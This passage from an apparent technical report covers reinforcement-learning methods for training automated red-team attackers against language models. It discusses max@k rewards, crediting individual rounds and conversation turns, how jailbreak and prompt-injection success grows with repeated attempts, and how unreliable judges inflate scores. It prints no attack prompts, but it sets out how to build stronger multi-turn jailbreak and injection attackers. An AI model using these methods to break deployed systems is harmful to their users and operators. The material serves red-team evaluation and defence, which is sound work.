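| 32 | 160 | 50% | 97% |

Policy 1 is better for a team that can run at most six sessions per goal. From seven sessions on, policy 2 breaks more goals, and it also finds weaknesses that policy 1 never would.

GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which gives extra weight to goals where success is rare, so it doesn't exactly follow the plain average. With a pass-or-fail score and large groups, a small gain in success probability counts about five times as much on a goal with a 1% success rate as on one with a 50% success rate. This extra weight helps, but it may not be enough.

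Ordinary training can make a model more likely to succeed in a single attempt but less likely to succeed at least once in many. In *The Best of N Worlds*, Bagirov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) trained a coding model with GRPO and rewarded it for the fraction of tests its programs passed. The share of CodeContests problems it solved in one attempt rose from 21.1% to 25.7%, while the share it solved within 128 attempts fell from 54.1% to 51.6%. Its outputs also became less varied.

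### Rewarding the best of several sessions

A more direct approach is to train on the best result from several sessions. This objective is called max@k, or pass@k when the reward is only 0 or 1. For $K$ independent sessions with rewards $R_1, \ldots, R_K$, it is

$$J_K = \mathbb{E}\left[\max(R_1, \ldots, R_K)\right].$$

If each $R_i$ is a best-round reward over five rounds, the maximum over $K$ sessions is also the maximum over all $5K$ attempts. Setting $K = 1$ gives the ordinary best-round objective.

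A session should now earn credit only for raising the maximum. If it scores 0.8 and the best of the other $K-1$ sessions scores 0.6, it contributed 0.2. If another session scored 0.9, it contributed nothing. With a group of more than $K$ sessions, the trainer can average this contribution over all the sets of $K-1$ others:

$$s_i = \mathbb{E}_{I}\left[\max\left(0,\; R_i - \max_{j \in I} R_j\right)\right],$$

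where $I$ is a random set of $K-1$ other sessions from the group. Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues (2026), in *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients*, point out a weakness in using $s_i$ directly. It is never negative, so no session counts as worse than average, and the updates are noisier than necessary. Their method, MaxPO, subtracts a baseline computed without session $i$, which makes the advantages in each group add up to zero. The resulting advantage has a simple meaning. It is the average best score in sets of $K$ sessions that include session $i$, minus the average best score in sets of $K$ that don't.

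The table below uses the earlier group, with rewards of 0.2, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8. The ordinary training column shows each reward minus the group average, before any division by the standard deviation.

| Session reward | Ordinary training | Raw contribution $s_i$, $K=2$ | MaxPO, $K=2$ | MaxPO, $K=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.20 | 0 | −0.20 | −0.13 |
| 0.2 | −0.20 | 0 | −0.20 | −0.13 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.13 | −0.07 | −0.13 |
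| 0.8 | +0.40 | 0.53 | +0.47 | +0.40 |

As $K$ rises, the session that scored 0.4 loses its advantage over the ones that scored 0.2, and only the top session gets positive credit.

The objective also shifts effort between goals. With a pass-or-fail reward and success probability $p$ per session, the gain from a small improvement in $p$ is

$$\frac{d}{dp}\left[1-(1-p)^K\right] = K(1-p)^{K-1}.$$

For $K = 32$ this is about 23 at $p = 0.01$, 1.2 at $p = 0.1$ and practically zero at $p = 0.5$. Training therefore concentrates on goals that the attacker rarely breaks, as a best-of-32 evaluation requires.

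Standard GRPO code can undo this shift. With pass-or-fail rewards, the max@k calculation gives all the successful sessions in a group one value and all the failed sessions another. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation then produces the same advantages that GRPO would compute from the original zeros and ones. The only exception is a group with so many successes that every set of $K$ contains one, where max@k gives no signal. A developer with a pass-or-fail scorer should leave out the division, as MaxPO does. With graded scores, the ranking among sessions still changes, but the division removes much of the shift between goals.

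Bagirov and colleagues tested max@k training on coding problems, sampling eight programs per problem. GRPO reuses each batch for several updates, and after the first update the samples no longer come from the current model, so they added a correction. The table gives the expected best score, as a fraction of tests passed, from one attempt and from 128.

| Training | CodeContests, 1 attempt | CodeContests, 128 attempts | LiveCodeBench, 1 attempt | LiveCodeBench, 128 attempts |
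|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.317 | 0.710 | 0.266 | 0.598 |
| Ordinary reward, one pass through the data | 0.401 | 0.701 | 0.343 | 0.608 |
| Ordinary reward, four passes | 0.404 | 0.703 | 0.347 | 0.627 |
| Credit for the best program only | 0.375 | 0.702 | 0.309 | 0.593 |
| max@k without the correction | 0.389 | 0.693 | 0.338 | 0.579 |
| max@k with the correction | 0.370 | 0.718 | 0.338 | 0.616 |

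Max@k training with the correction improved the best-of-128 score on both benchmarks and on three others the researchers tried. Without the correction, the scores on the first two fell below those of the untrained model, so the details of the implementation matter as much as the objective. Crediting only the best program also did worse here than no training.

The case for max@k is weaker when it is compared with ordinary training than with no training. On CodeContests, max@k scored 0.017 higher than one pass of ordinary training at 128 attempts, but 0.031 lower at one attempt. On LiveCodeBench, four passes of ordinary training beat one pass of max@k at both 1 and 128 attempts. Longer ordinary training is a serious alternative for anyone choosing an attacker reward.

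Takashiro and colleagues trained two models on mathematics and compared MaxPO with an earlier method that uses the raw contribution $s_i$. With MaxPO, the share of problems solved within 256 attempts, averaged over five benchmarks, was 5.2% higher for one model and 2.4% higher for the other. On one of the models, an approximate measure of noise in the updates was 77.4% lower by the end of training. GRPO was competitive when the models had few attempts, but MaxPO overtook it as the number grew. These results used $K = 2$, so the training value of $K$ doesn't have to match the number of attempts in the evaluation.

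Starting with a small $K$ also has theoretical support. Poiani, Bernasconi and Celli (2026) proved in *Theoretical Foundations of max@k Reinforcement Learning* that learning a near-optimal policy for the best of $K$ attempts can take about $K$ times as many samples as learning to maximise the average. The hard cases involve rare successes. If two actions each succeed about once in $K$ tries and their success rates differ by $\varepsilon/K$, always choosing the worse one lowers the best-of-$K$ success rate by about $\varepsilon$. Telling the two rates apart takes on the order of $K/\varepsilon^2$ trials, compared with $1/\varepsilon^2$ when maximising the average.

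For 32 sessions, that would mean 32 times as much data. The proof concerns the worst case among small decision problems in which the learner can sample any situation at will. Training a language model is very different, so the factor is better read as a warning about noise than as an estimate of the data needed.

### Rounds that build on one another

The methods of Bagirov and colleagues and Takashiro and colleagues assume independent samples, and both groups leave dependent attempts to future work. Refinement rounds aren't independent, because each attack builds on earlier results, but separate sessions are if the attacker starts each one afresh with the same weights. A developer can therefore apply max@k to whole sessions, with the best-round score as each session's reward, but shouldn't treat the 160 rounds as independent samples.

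The same mistake can badly distort an evaluation. Suppose 3 of 32 sessions succeed on a goal, and each of the three contains four successful rounds because the attacker repeats what worked. The chance that a random eight of these sessions include a success is

$$1 - \binom{29}{8} \Big/ \binom{32}{8} \approx 59\%.$$

Eight sessions contain 40 attempts. An evaluator who pools all 160 rounds, counts 12 successes and sets $N = 40$ gets 97% from the same data. Pooling can also err in the other direction when the attacker needs several failures before it finds something that works.

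Poiani and colleagues allow later attempts to depend on earlier ones and show why this helps. Suppose the attacker has two rounds. A safe attack scores 0.5 nine times in ten and otherwise 0, and a risky one scores 1 a quarter of the time and otherwise 0. An attacker that must plan both rounds in advance does best with one of each, for an expected best score of 0.59. An attacker that sees the first result can start with the safe attack, then switch to the risky one if it works or repeat the safe one if it fails, which raises the expected best score to 0.61. The gain is small here, but on some problems with many attempts, adapting improves the result by a factor of about 1.24.

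They also proved that an ideal policy needs to remember only the best score from earlier attempts and the progress made in the current one. This holds when the policy already fully accounts for how the environment behaves. An attacker facing an unfamiliar defence has to learn how the defence behaves from its failures, so it also needs the details of earlier responses. This probably explains why access to history mattered so much more in the control experiment by Jain and colleagues.

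### How the number of attempts changes published results

Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures on how attack success varies with the number of attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that in a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, a single strong prompt injection got past Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases. The rate was 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with 100.

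A constant success rate of 4.7% per attempt would give 38% after ten attempts and 99% after 100. Gray Swan's result was fairly close to this after ten attempts but far lower after 100, which suggests that some scenarios are much harder to break than others. If 63% of scenarios could be broken on 7.5% of attempts and the rest never could, the success rates after one, ten and 100 attempts would be 4.7%, 34% and 63%, almost exactly what Gray Swan found. Other mixtures would also fit, including some where success keeps rising slowly beyond 100 attempts, so the 37% of scenarios that were not broken may not be safe.

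Attack success depends on the setting as well as the number of attempts. VentureBeat reported figures from the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Within 200 attempts, the success rate was 78.6% without additional safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a constrained coding environment, all 200 attempts failed.

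Extrapolating from a few attempts to many is risky because success doesn't always grow with the number of attempts in the same way. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, found that an injected attack can make success grow exponentially with the number of samples, rather than at a slow polynomial rate. Differences between goals can also slow the growth. If the goals' per-attempt success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the share of goals still unbroken after $N$ attempts is $1/(N+1)$, which shrinks far more slowly than $(1-p)^N$ for any fixed $p$ above zero.

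Developers don't all report comparable numbers. A later VentureBeat comparison covered the May 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.8, which gives success rates at 1, 10 and 100 attempts on one benchmark and at 1 and 200 attempts for coding and computer use. OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5, and Google published no prompt injection evaluation for its Gemini 3 models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the newer Claude Opus 5.5 states that the model performed similarly to or better than Opus 5 on every prompt injection evaluation in the card.

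An average success rate per attempt doesn't determine how many scenarios an attacker can break with repeated attempts. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives an average rate of 3.77% per attempt for indirect attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol. If all scenarios were equally hard and attempts were independent, 100 attempts per scenario would produce at least one success in 98% of scenarios. That share would stay at 3.77% if attacks always succeeded in the same 3.77% of scenarios and never in the others. The 84% that OpenAI reports for its attacker GPT-Red against an older model is a share of scenarios, so it isn't comparable with the per-attempt figure.

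The most useful $N$ depends on how many times a real attacker could try. If a service blocks an account after five suspicious requests, its developers might focus on success within five attempts, while an agent that reads email from strangers may face hundreds of variations on one attack. Few developers can be sure of that number, so they should report success at several values of $N$, along with how many attempts they stored and whether those attempts were independent. They should also audit the judge more carefully as $N$ grows, because more attempts give it more chances to mark a failed attack as a success.

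## Dividing the session's reward among its rounds

Each session gets one reward but contains five attacks. Dividing the reward among them is a credit assignment problem. Neither a best-round reward nor applying max@k to whole sessions solves it, because both only determine the reward for the whole session.

### Giving every round the best score

The simplest method treats the session as one long output and gives every round in it the same advantage. Suppose four sessions on one goal have best scores of 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation about 0.27, so GRPO gives the sessions advantages of roughly +1.46, +0.37, −0.73 and −1.10.

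Suppose the first two sessions are A and B from earlier, with scores of 0.2, 0.9, 0.4, 0.3, 0.1 for A and 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.6 for B. All five attacks in session A receive +1.46. The update therefore reinforces A's failed last attack, which scored 0.1, as strongly as the one that scored 0.9, and four times as strongly as B's last attack, which scored 0.6. *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents* (2025) attributes unstable training and weak results on long tasks to this kind of uniform credit.

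Uniform credit does less harm on average than the example suggests. After round two of session A, the best score is already 0.9, and only a higher score can change the session's reward. If the trainer could replay the session from that point many times, nearly every continuation would receive the same +1.46. Reinforcing all continuations equally has no net effect, because their probabilities must still add up to one. But the trainer samples only one continuation and reinforces whatever the attacker happened to write in it. This mostly adds noise, so the developer needs more sessions to train the attacker.

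### Other ways to share the reward

The table applies several schemes to session A. The numbers are the rewards of each round before GRPO subtracts any average.

| Reward for each round | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Session's best score | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Own score | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Best score from this round on | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
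| Improvement on the record so far | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All improvements from this round on | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Discounted sum, $\gamma = 0.4$ | 0.65 | 1.11 | 0.54 | 0.34 | 0.10 |
| Discounted maximum, $\gamma = 0.8$ | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 |

Rewarding each round by its own score avoids crediting failures after the peak, but it undervalues useful failures before it. The attack in round one scored only 0.2, yet the target's response may have shown the attacker what to try next. This training gives the attacker no incentive to send a probe that will probably fail but would reveal something about the defence.

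Rewarding each round with the best score from that round on gives the first attack credit for what followed, but it can teach the wrong choice once the attacker already has a good score. In an example from Veviurko and colleagues, an agent has already scored 6 and can choose between two last moves. The gamble scores 12 or 0 and the safer move scores 9 or 7, with both outcomes equally likely in each case. Counting the earlier 6, the best score averages 9 with the gamble and 8 with the safer move, so the gamble is better. But the best score from the last move on is that move's own score, which averages 6 for the gamble and 8 for the safer move, so training on it would teach the agent the safer move.

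Rewarding each round for its improvement on the record correctly favors the gamble. The gamble adds 6 half the time, for an average gain of 3, while the safer move adds 3 or 1, for an average gain of 2. Resending a working attack earns nothing, so a red-team attacker has a reason to use its last round on something new.

### Why the improvements add up to the best score

Let $M_t$ be the highest score in the first $t$ rounds, with $M_0 = 0$, and assume that scores are never negative. The improvement in round $t$ is

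$$d_t = \max(0,\; s_t - M_{t-1}).$$

If $s_t$ beats the record, the new record is $M_t = s_t$, so $d_t = M_t - M_{t-1}$. If it doesn't, the record stays the same and both $d_t$ and $M_t - M_{t-1}$ are zero. The two are therefore equal in every round, and adding them up cancels everything except the ends:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} d_t = (M_1 - M_0) + (M_2 - M_1) + \cdots + (M_T - M_{T-1}) = M_T = \max_{1 \le t \le T} s_t.$$

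In session A the improvements are 0.2 and 0.7, which add up to 0.9. In session B they are 0.3, 0.1, 0.1, 0 and 0.1, which add up to 0.6.

Nägele, Olle and colleagues (2024), in *Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives using Reinforcement Learning*, prove a general version. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises a sum of rewards. To maximise some other function of the scores, such as their maximum, minimum or product, a developer can reward the agent at each step with the change in that function's value. These rewards add up to the function's final value. This holds for every policy, even in random environments, so the developer can use a standard learning algorithm unmodified. For the maximum, the first reward is the first score, so the method also works when scores can be negative.

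Research on maximising the best reward goes back to at least 2006, when Quah and Quek adapted Q-learning, a standard algorithm, for this purpose. Gottipati and colleagues later rediscovered the same algorithm. To handle random outcomes, Veviurko and colleagues had the learner track the best reward so far. Nägele and colleagues describe their method as effectively equivalent to Veviurko's when the goal is to maximise the best reward, but they change the rewards instead of the algorithm.

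Both methods require the agent to know its record, since the right choice depends on it. Nägele and colleagues show that leaving out such information hurts performance in a two-step problem where the goal is to keep the lowest reward high. The best policy averages −0.15, while an earlier method that ignores past rewards finds one that averages −0.5. An attacker that reads all its earlier scores already has its record, but a developer who shortens the history to save space should keep the best score in it.

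The improvement rewards also no longer add up to the session's best score if the trainer discounts later rewards, as *Stochastic Dynamics on Persistence Diagram Space via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out for improvement rewards in general. With a discount of 0.8 per round, session A's improvements are worth $0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.7 = 0.76$ instead of 0.9. That may be acceptable if extra rounds are expensive, but with only five rounds there is little need for a discount.

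### From improvements to advantages

Reinforcement learning normally credits an action with all the rewards that follow it. When the rewards are record improvements, round $t$ gets $M_T - M_{t-1}$, the session's final best score minus the record before that round. In session A, round one gets 0.9, round two gets 0.7, and the rest get nothing.

This differs from the simplest scheme only by $M_{t-1}$, which was already fixed when the attacker began round $t$. Subtracting it leaves the average update unchanged (apart from GRPO's rescaling and clipping) and usually reduces the noise. Unlike the improvement bonus in MM-ReCoder, it also gives the attacker no reason to start badly on purpose. If the first attack had scored 0 instead of 0.2, the second would have gained 0.9 instead of 0.7, leaving the total unchanged.

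GRPO's division by the standard deviation can spoil this if the trainer compares each round only with the same round in other sessions. Suppose session C opens with 0.1 and session D with 0.2, and neither sets a record in the last round. From round two on, the four sessions improve by 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 and 0, and A's advantage is about +1.57. In round five, only B improves, from 0.5 to 0.6, and its advantage is about +1.73. The update rewards a late gain of 0.1 more than an earlier gain of 0.7. Subtracting the averages without dividing gives A 0.4 and B 0.075, which is much more sensible.

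Even then, the comparison between sessions isn't quite fair. If scores go up to 1, session A can improve by at most 0.1 after round two, while session D could still improve by 0.8. A's later rounds will tend to look below average because it did well early on. This again adds noise more than bias. Comparing sessions with similar records would reduce the noise. Starting several continuations from the same point would too, but it requires more attempts on the target. Tang and colleagues did something similar when they gave all the sessions in a group the same first attempt.

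### Tests of the record-improvement reward

Nägele and colleagues tested the idea on problems where an agent changes an object step by step to lower its cost. Their comparison agent received the change in cost at each step as its reward. Those changes add up to the difference in cost between the first and last versions, so it in effect learned from the last result, while the new agent learned from the best one.

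In one task, agents had 20 steps to simplify diagrams of quantum processes. The agent trained on its final result needed about twice as many training steps to reach peak performance as Nägele and colleagues' agent, which was trained on its best result. They attribute this to exploration, since their agent loses nothing by making a diagram temporarily worse, and its choices stayed more varied during training. On a small artificial problem, they also found that their method's updates were less noisy early in training.

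In five quantum error correction tasks that involved preparing particular quantum states, average performance over the course of training was 3% to 62% higher with the record-improvement reward. The reward made almost no difference in five other tasks, which involved finding new error-correcting codes. Learning also started slowly in problems with many hundreds of steps, because an agent that mostly makes things worse receives zero reward at nearly every step. A five-round session is much shorter, but an attacker that fails every round against a strong target would have the same problem under a pass-or-fail scorer.

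### Lessons from GPU code

The Kevin experiments are the closest published comparison of round-by-round rewards for refinement. Baronio and colleagues first considered the two simplest schemes. Rewarding each kernel with its own score gave no credit to early, slow kernels for leading to fast ones later. Giving every round the session's best score ignored what each round contributed and used the samples inefficiently. Their discussion gives no figures for either scheme, so it isn't clear how badly either performed.

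The solution was to treat each round as a separate training example. For every task, the model ran 16 sessions of four rounds, and in each round it could read its earlier kernels, short summaries of its reasoning and the test results. A correct kernel scored 0.3 plus its speedup over a reference program, and an incorrect one scored zero. Each round's reward was the discounted sum or maximum of its own score and the scores of later rounds. The trainer compared all 64 examples for a task together.

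The sum with $\gamma = 0.4$ improved most over eight rounds, but the maximum with $\gamma = 0.8$ did better with fewer rounds. The sum rewards producing several good kernels, while the maximum rewards leading up to one very good kernel.

The comparison across rounds may help explain why the lower discount worked better with the sum. If four rounds all score the same, the first receives 2.95 times as much reward as the last with $\gamma = 0.8$, but only 1.62 times as much with $\gamma = 0.4$. The last round looks worse than average only because no rounds follow it. Baronio and colleagues don't offer this explanation. Comparing each round only with the same round in other sessions would test it.

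The final model, trained with the sum, found a correct kernel for 82% of test tasks when given 16 sessions of eight rounds. A model trained on single attempts also reached 82%, but its average speedup was 0.85, compared with 1.10 for the multi-round model. Training over several rounds seems to have helped the model more with improving working solutions than with finding them.

Refinement rounds against a fresh target have much the same structure as rounds of kernel refinement. But a kernel can often be made faster after it works, while an attack that scores close to 1 has almost no room to improve. The discounted sum would then reward the attacker for resending it. If session A had repeated its 0.9 in rounds three to five, the sum for round two would be 1.46 instead of 1.11. Repetition could be useful for a developer who wants attacks that work reliably, but it wastes rounds if the aim is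 to find a stronger attack.

A kernel's correctness and speed also change little when it runs again, while an attack may work only once. The Kevin results are a good reason to include a discounted sum in a comparison of attacker rewards, but not to assume it will perform best. Crediting each round with all improvements from that round on would be the natural alternative for a best-round objective. Neither Baronio and colleagues nor any of the attacker studies below tried it.

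### Paying each conversation turn for its own response

Research on assigning credit when training attackers has mostly dealt with conversations, where an early message can change how the target responds to every later one. *Learning to Attack and Defend* still rewards each turn based only on the target's response to that turn. Its method, AdvGRPO, treats each turn as a separate training example and compares all turns across sessions with the same goal. A message that triggers a refusal receives almost no reward, even if the conversation later succeeds.

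This could discourage messages that only prepare for later ones, but a second reward partly compensates. For that reward, a judge model reads the attacker's messages as a series and scores them partly on how well they progress. The trainer standardises the two rewards separately before combining them, so the one that varies more doesn't dominate.

AdvGRPO's larger attacker succeeded on 91.0% of HarmBench goals in conversations of up to five turns with GPT-4.1, its target in training, up from 60.0% before training. A SEMA attacker of the same size, trained on the score of the last response, reached 84.5%. On AdvBench, another set of goals, SEMA scored slightly higher (92.5% against 90.0%). SEMA also writes all its messages in advance, so the credit rule is only one of several possible reasons for these differences. The paper's ablations, which remove one component at a time, concern training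 the attacker and defender together and leave the credit rule unchanged.

Own-score credit fails when the harm lies only in the combination of responses, because a scorer that sees one response at a time gives every turn zero. *Reflections and Fragments* proves that a defender can't always recognise such attacks from a fixed number of recent messages either, because the decisive information may be older. A scorer presumably has the same limitation, so it should read the whole conversation.

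### Adding credit for later turns

Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *MJ*, studied how much it helps to credit a turn for what happens afterwards. Their starting point is the sum of the scores in a session. How far session $i$ lies above the group average splits into two parts at any turn $t$:

$$R_i - \bar{R} = \sum_{k<t} (s_{i,k} - \bar{s}_k) + \sum_{k \ge t} (s_{i,k} - \bar{s}_k),$$

where $\bar{s}_k$ is the group's average score at turn $k$. The attacker's message at turn $t$ can affect only the second part. Giving every turn the same advantage includes the first part too, and this can even reverse a ranking. A session that goes better from turn four on can receive less credit for turn four than one that merely started well.

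Their method, DC-GRPO, drops the first part. It compares each turn with the same turn in the other sessions and gives it an advantage of

$$A_{i,t} = I_{i,t} + \alpha F_{i,t}.$$

Here $I_{i,t}$ is the standardised score of the current response, $F_{i,t}$ is the standardised sum of all later scores, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of those later scores. With $\alpha = 0$, each turn gets credit only for its own score. A second version adds the current and later scores before standardising the total, so variation within the group determines their weights.

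Park and colleagues trained a small attacker, Qwen3-4B, against Llama-3.1-8B in five-turn conversations, with ten sessions per group. They used different judge models for training and for the main tests, which reduces the risk of rewarding the attacker for fooling a particular judge. They counted a goal as achieved if any turn succeeded in any of three sessions. On the training target, the success rate was 90.6% with $\alpha = 0$, 95.9% with $\alpha = 0.5$ and 97.3% with $\alpha = 1$. On four other targets, the average success rates for the same three settings were 73.1%, 79.7% and 78.9%.

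Credit for later turns thus helped overall, but not on the most resistant target, gpt-oss-20b, which the attacker had not seen in training. Averaged over the three benchmarks, attackers trained with own-score credit or with $\alpha = 0.5$ each succeeded on about 29% of goals against this target, compared with 22% for $\alpha = 1$ and 14% for the second version. A developer who plans to use the attacker on a stronger model therefore has reason to test it on that model before choosing a credit rule.

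Park and colleagues also compared DC-GRPO with the simplest use of a final-round reward, which gives every round the standardised score of the last response. The table shows average success rates on the training target and three other targets, this time without gpt-oss-20b.

| Credit for each turn | Three sessions, training target | Three sessions, other targets | One session, training target | One session, other targets |
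|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score of the last response | 97.2% | 95.5% | 84.1% | 84.2% |
| Own and later scores, $\alpha = 1$ | 98.6% | 96.7% | 87.4% | 87.5% |
| Own and later scores, weights from the group | 96.8% | 96.6% | 87.8% | 88.7% |

With three sessions per goal, DC-GRPO and the simpler rule differ by about one percentage point, and one version of DC-GRPO scores slightly lower than the simpler rule on the training target. With one session, DC-GRPO leads by three to four points. Extra sessions seem to make up for a cruder credit rule, at least on targets this weak, so a team that runs many sessions per goal may gain little from a better one.

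Most of the one-session gain on other targets comes from Gemma-2-9B, where the success rate rose from about 68% to 82% with weights from the group. The rate barely changed on Qwen2.5-7B and fell by about one percentage point on Mistral-7B. Park and colleagues repeated the one-session evaluation five times but don't report how much the results vary between training runs.

The comparison also changes both which responses are scored and how the credit is divided among turns. One attacker learns from only the last response, while the others learn from the responses at every turn. The test counts success at any turn, which favours a reward that counts every turn. The comparison doesn't include a run that gives every turn the same total score, which would show how much of the gain comes from dividing the credit. It also doesn't include a best-round reward, which would match the test most closely.

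Summing scores over a conversation of fixed length also rewards early success, because each further harmful response adds to the total. Among successful sessions, the DC-GRPO attacker first succeeded at turn 1.67 on average, compared with 3.06 for Park and colleagues' reproduction of SEMA. Succeeding earlier could be valuable when extra turns risk a block, but it is weak evidence of which attacker would find the strongest attack.

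### Removing a turn to measure its contribution

TRACE, the method in *Not All Turns Matter*, tests more directly whether a turn mattered by removing it. For each successful session, it deletes one earlier message and its response, keeps the attacker's last message, and asks the target to respond again. The drop in the final response's harmfulness determines the deleted turn's share of the credit.

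In successful sessions, 47.1% of the turns tested were critical, meaning that the final response was safe without them. The other 52.9% looked redundant. In failed sessions, removing a turn made no difference in 94.1% of cases. In the remaining 5.9%, the final response became harmful, which suggests that the deleted turn had been hindering the attack.

These percentages are rough estimates of what each turn contributed. If the target's responses vary between runs, it may refuse on the second try even when the deleted turn was irrelevant, which would make too many turns look critical. Two turns that have the same effect can also both look unimportant, because removing either one alone changes nothing.

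TRACE turns the measured drops into multipliers that average 1 over the session, so critical turns receive more of the session's advantage and redundant ones less. Removing turns reveals little in failed sessions, so there TRACE instead gives more of the blame to messages that strayed from the goal, or that were more or less openly harmful than is usual at that stage of a successful conversation. TRACE also applies a separate penalty to any message that the target refuses.

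The researchers added these parts one at a time and measured success in a single session, averaged over three targets and three benchmarks.

| Training | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 29.0% |
| GRPO with equal credit for every turn | 72.4% |
| Added credit from removing turns in successful sessions | 77.5% |
| Added penalties for unsuitable turns in failed sessions | 81.6% |
| Added penalty for refusals | 85.0% |

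Sessions stop at the first success here, so the comparison with plain GRPO is close to a test of credit assignment under a best-round reward. Credit from removing turns accounts for about 5 of the 12.6 points gained. The rest comes from penalties that use extra information, such as what successful conversations usually look like and whether the target refused. With that credit alone, success on one benchmark against Llama-3.1-8B fell from 74.6% to 69.7%, though this is a difference of only two or three goals out of 55.

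The method needs up to four additional target responses for each successful five-turn session. The extra compute is manageable when success is rare, but it grows as the attacker improves.

This method can't be applied unchanged to refinement rounds. A fresh target never sees the earlier attacks, so there is nothing to delete from its context. The developer would have to delete the round from the attacker's history, have the attacker write the next attack again, and compare the scores. But the attacker would write something different even with the round left in, so the developer would learn little from one retry. Averaging over many retries would help, but those attempts might be better used on new sessions.

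Another method with the same name avoids retries. *TRACE* (2026) trains agents that search for answers to questions. After each tool call, a fixed reference model estimates how probable the correct answer has become, and the agent earns credit for the change in that estimate. Combined with ordinary GRPO, this raised the average score on four search benchmarks from 29.5 to 34.0 for a small model and from 32.5 to 38.1 for a larger one.

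The perplexity scores used by Nasr and colleagues offer something similar for attackers, because they measure how close the target is to producing a particular text. They can show progress between two failed rounds without extra attempts. But they require access to the target's probabilities and a known output, so they suit a prompt injection meant to trigger one exact command better than a jailbreak with many possible harmful answers.

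## Checking whether the best score was luck

Every way of sharing credit among rounds relies on scores that are partly luck. A target may refuse an attack on one run and comply with it on the next, and scorers make mistakes. The highest of several scores is more likely than the others to have come from a lucky run or a scoring mistake in the attacker's favor, so a best-round reward tends to overstate how well the attack works.

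### How much a maximum adds by chance

Call an attack's average score over many reruns its true score. Suppose all five attacks in a session have the same true score $q$, and each measured score adds random noise $e_t$ that averages zero. The expected best-round reward is then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_t\,(q + e_t)\right] = q + \mathbb{E}\left[\max_t\, e_t\right].$$

The last term is positive even though the noise averages zero. For normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1, it is about 1.16 for five draws and 2.7 for 160. If every attack has a true score of 0.5 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, the best of five attacks scores about 0.62 on average and the best of 160 about 0.77. Reruns of either winner would average 0.5. When some attacks are better than others, luck adds less to the winner's score, but the score is still too high on average.

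A pass-or-fail scorer can mistake a failed attempt for a success. More attempts make at least one such error more likely, just as they make a real success more likely. The table gives the chance of at least one false success when every attempt failed, assuming the scorer's errors are independent.

| Share of failures the scorer passes | 5 attempts | 50 attempts | 160 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.9% | 39.5% | 80% |
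| 2% | 9.6% | 64% | 96% |
| 9.6% | 39.5% | 99% | Over 99.9% |

A scorer with a 2% error rate thus credits about one hopeless session in ten, and nearly every hopeless set of 160 attempts.

The last row uses a rate measured in *ATTCK-R* (2026), a paper on long jailbreak conversations that compared its judge model with human labels on 279 responses. The judge wrongly counted 15 of the 157 responses that people considered harmless as violations (9.6%) and missed 18 of the 122 that they considered violations (14.8%). Errors may cluster on certain goals, in which case fewer goals would receive a false success than the table suggests.

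The same judge is much less reliable against a strong target. In the validation sample, 44% of the responses were violations, and 87% of the responses that the judge passed were real violations. If only 5% of attempts succeed, the judge passes about 85% of the successes and 9.6% of the failures. The measured success rate is then 13%, and about two thirds of the successes it counts are false. A developer who validates a judge on an easy target can therefore be badly misled about a hard one.

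### What luck does to training

Rewarding the best round favors attacks whose scores vary. If one attack always scores 0.5 and a family of attacks averages 0.4 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the best of five rounds from the family averages about 0.52. The attacker therefore gets a higher reward for attacks that are worse on average.

If scores vary because the target sometimes complies, the high scores record real failures, which a red team may want to find. But if the scorer is unreliable, rewarding the best round is a mistake because the attacker gets extra reward for scoring errors.

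Judging an attack by its best result can strongly favour methods whose results vary more. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Beyer, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) compares the usual objective for a gradient-based attack, which pushes the target towards one compliant opening, with an objective that only makes the target's opening word less predictable. Against Llama-3.1-8B, the second objective succeeded on fewer goals with a single try (29% against 37%) but on more within 50 tries (84% against 79%). Against Gemma 3 1B, it was well behind with one try (6% against 20%) but not far behind within 50 (79% against 87%). The experiment didn't involve training an attacker model, but a best-round reward would create the same preference for erratic results.

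GRPO can magnify scoring errors because it compares sessions with one another. Suppose a group has 32 sessions of five rounds, every round fails, and the scorer wrongly passes 2% of failures. About three sessions will be wrongly marked as successes. Dividing by the group's standard deviation gives each of those three an advantage of about +3.1, while the others get about −0.3. In a group where half the sessions really succeed, a successful session gets only +1. With a perfect scorer, the group in which every round fails would have produced no update.

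If the errors are unrelated to what the attacker wrote, they push the weights in random directions and mostly cancel over many updates, though they make training slower and noisier. Errors that depend on the attacker's wording don't cancel, and the attacker can learn to cause them.

When sessions stop at the first success, a false success also takes away the remaining rounds. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) describes this problem in a search that ended once a classifier reported a harmful response. On two models, success appeared to level off as the number of attempts grew, because human reviewers overturned some of the classifier's verdicts after the search had stopped trying on those goals. A lenient scorer can therefore make a target look either more or less safe than it is.

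### How often a successful attack works again

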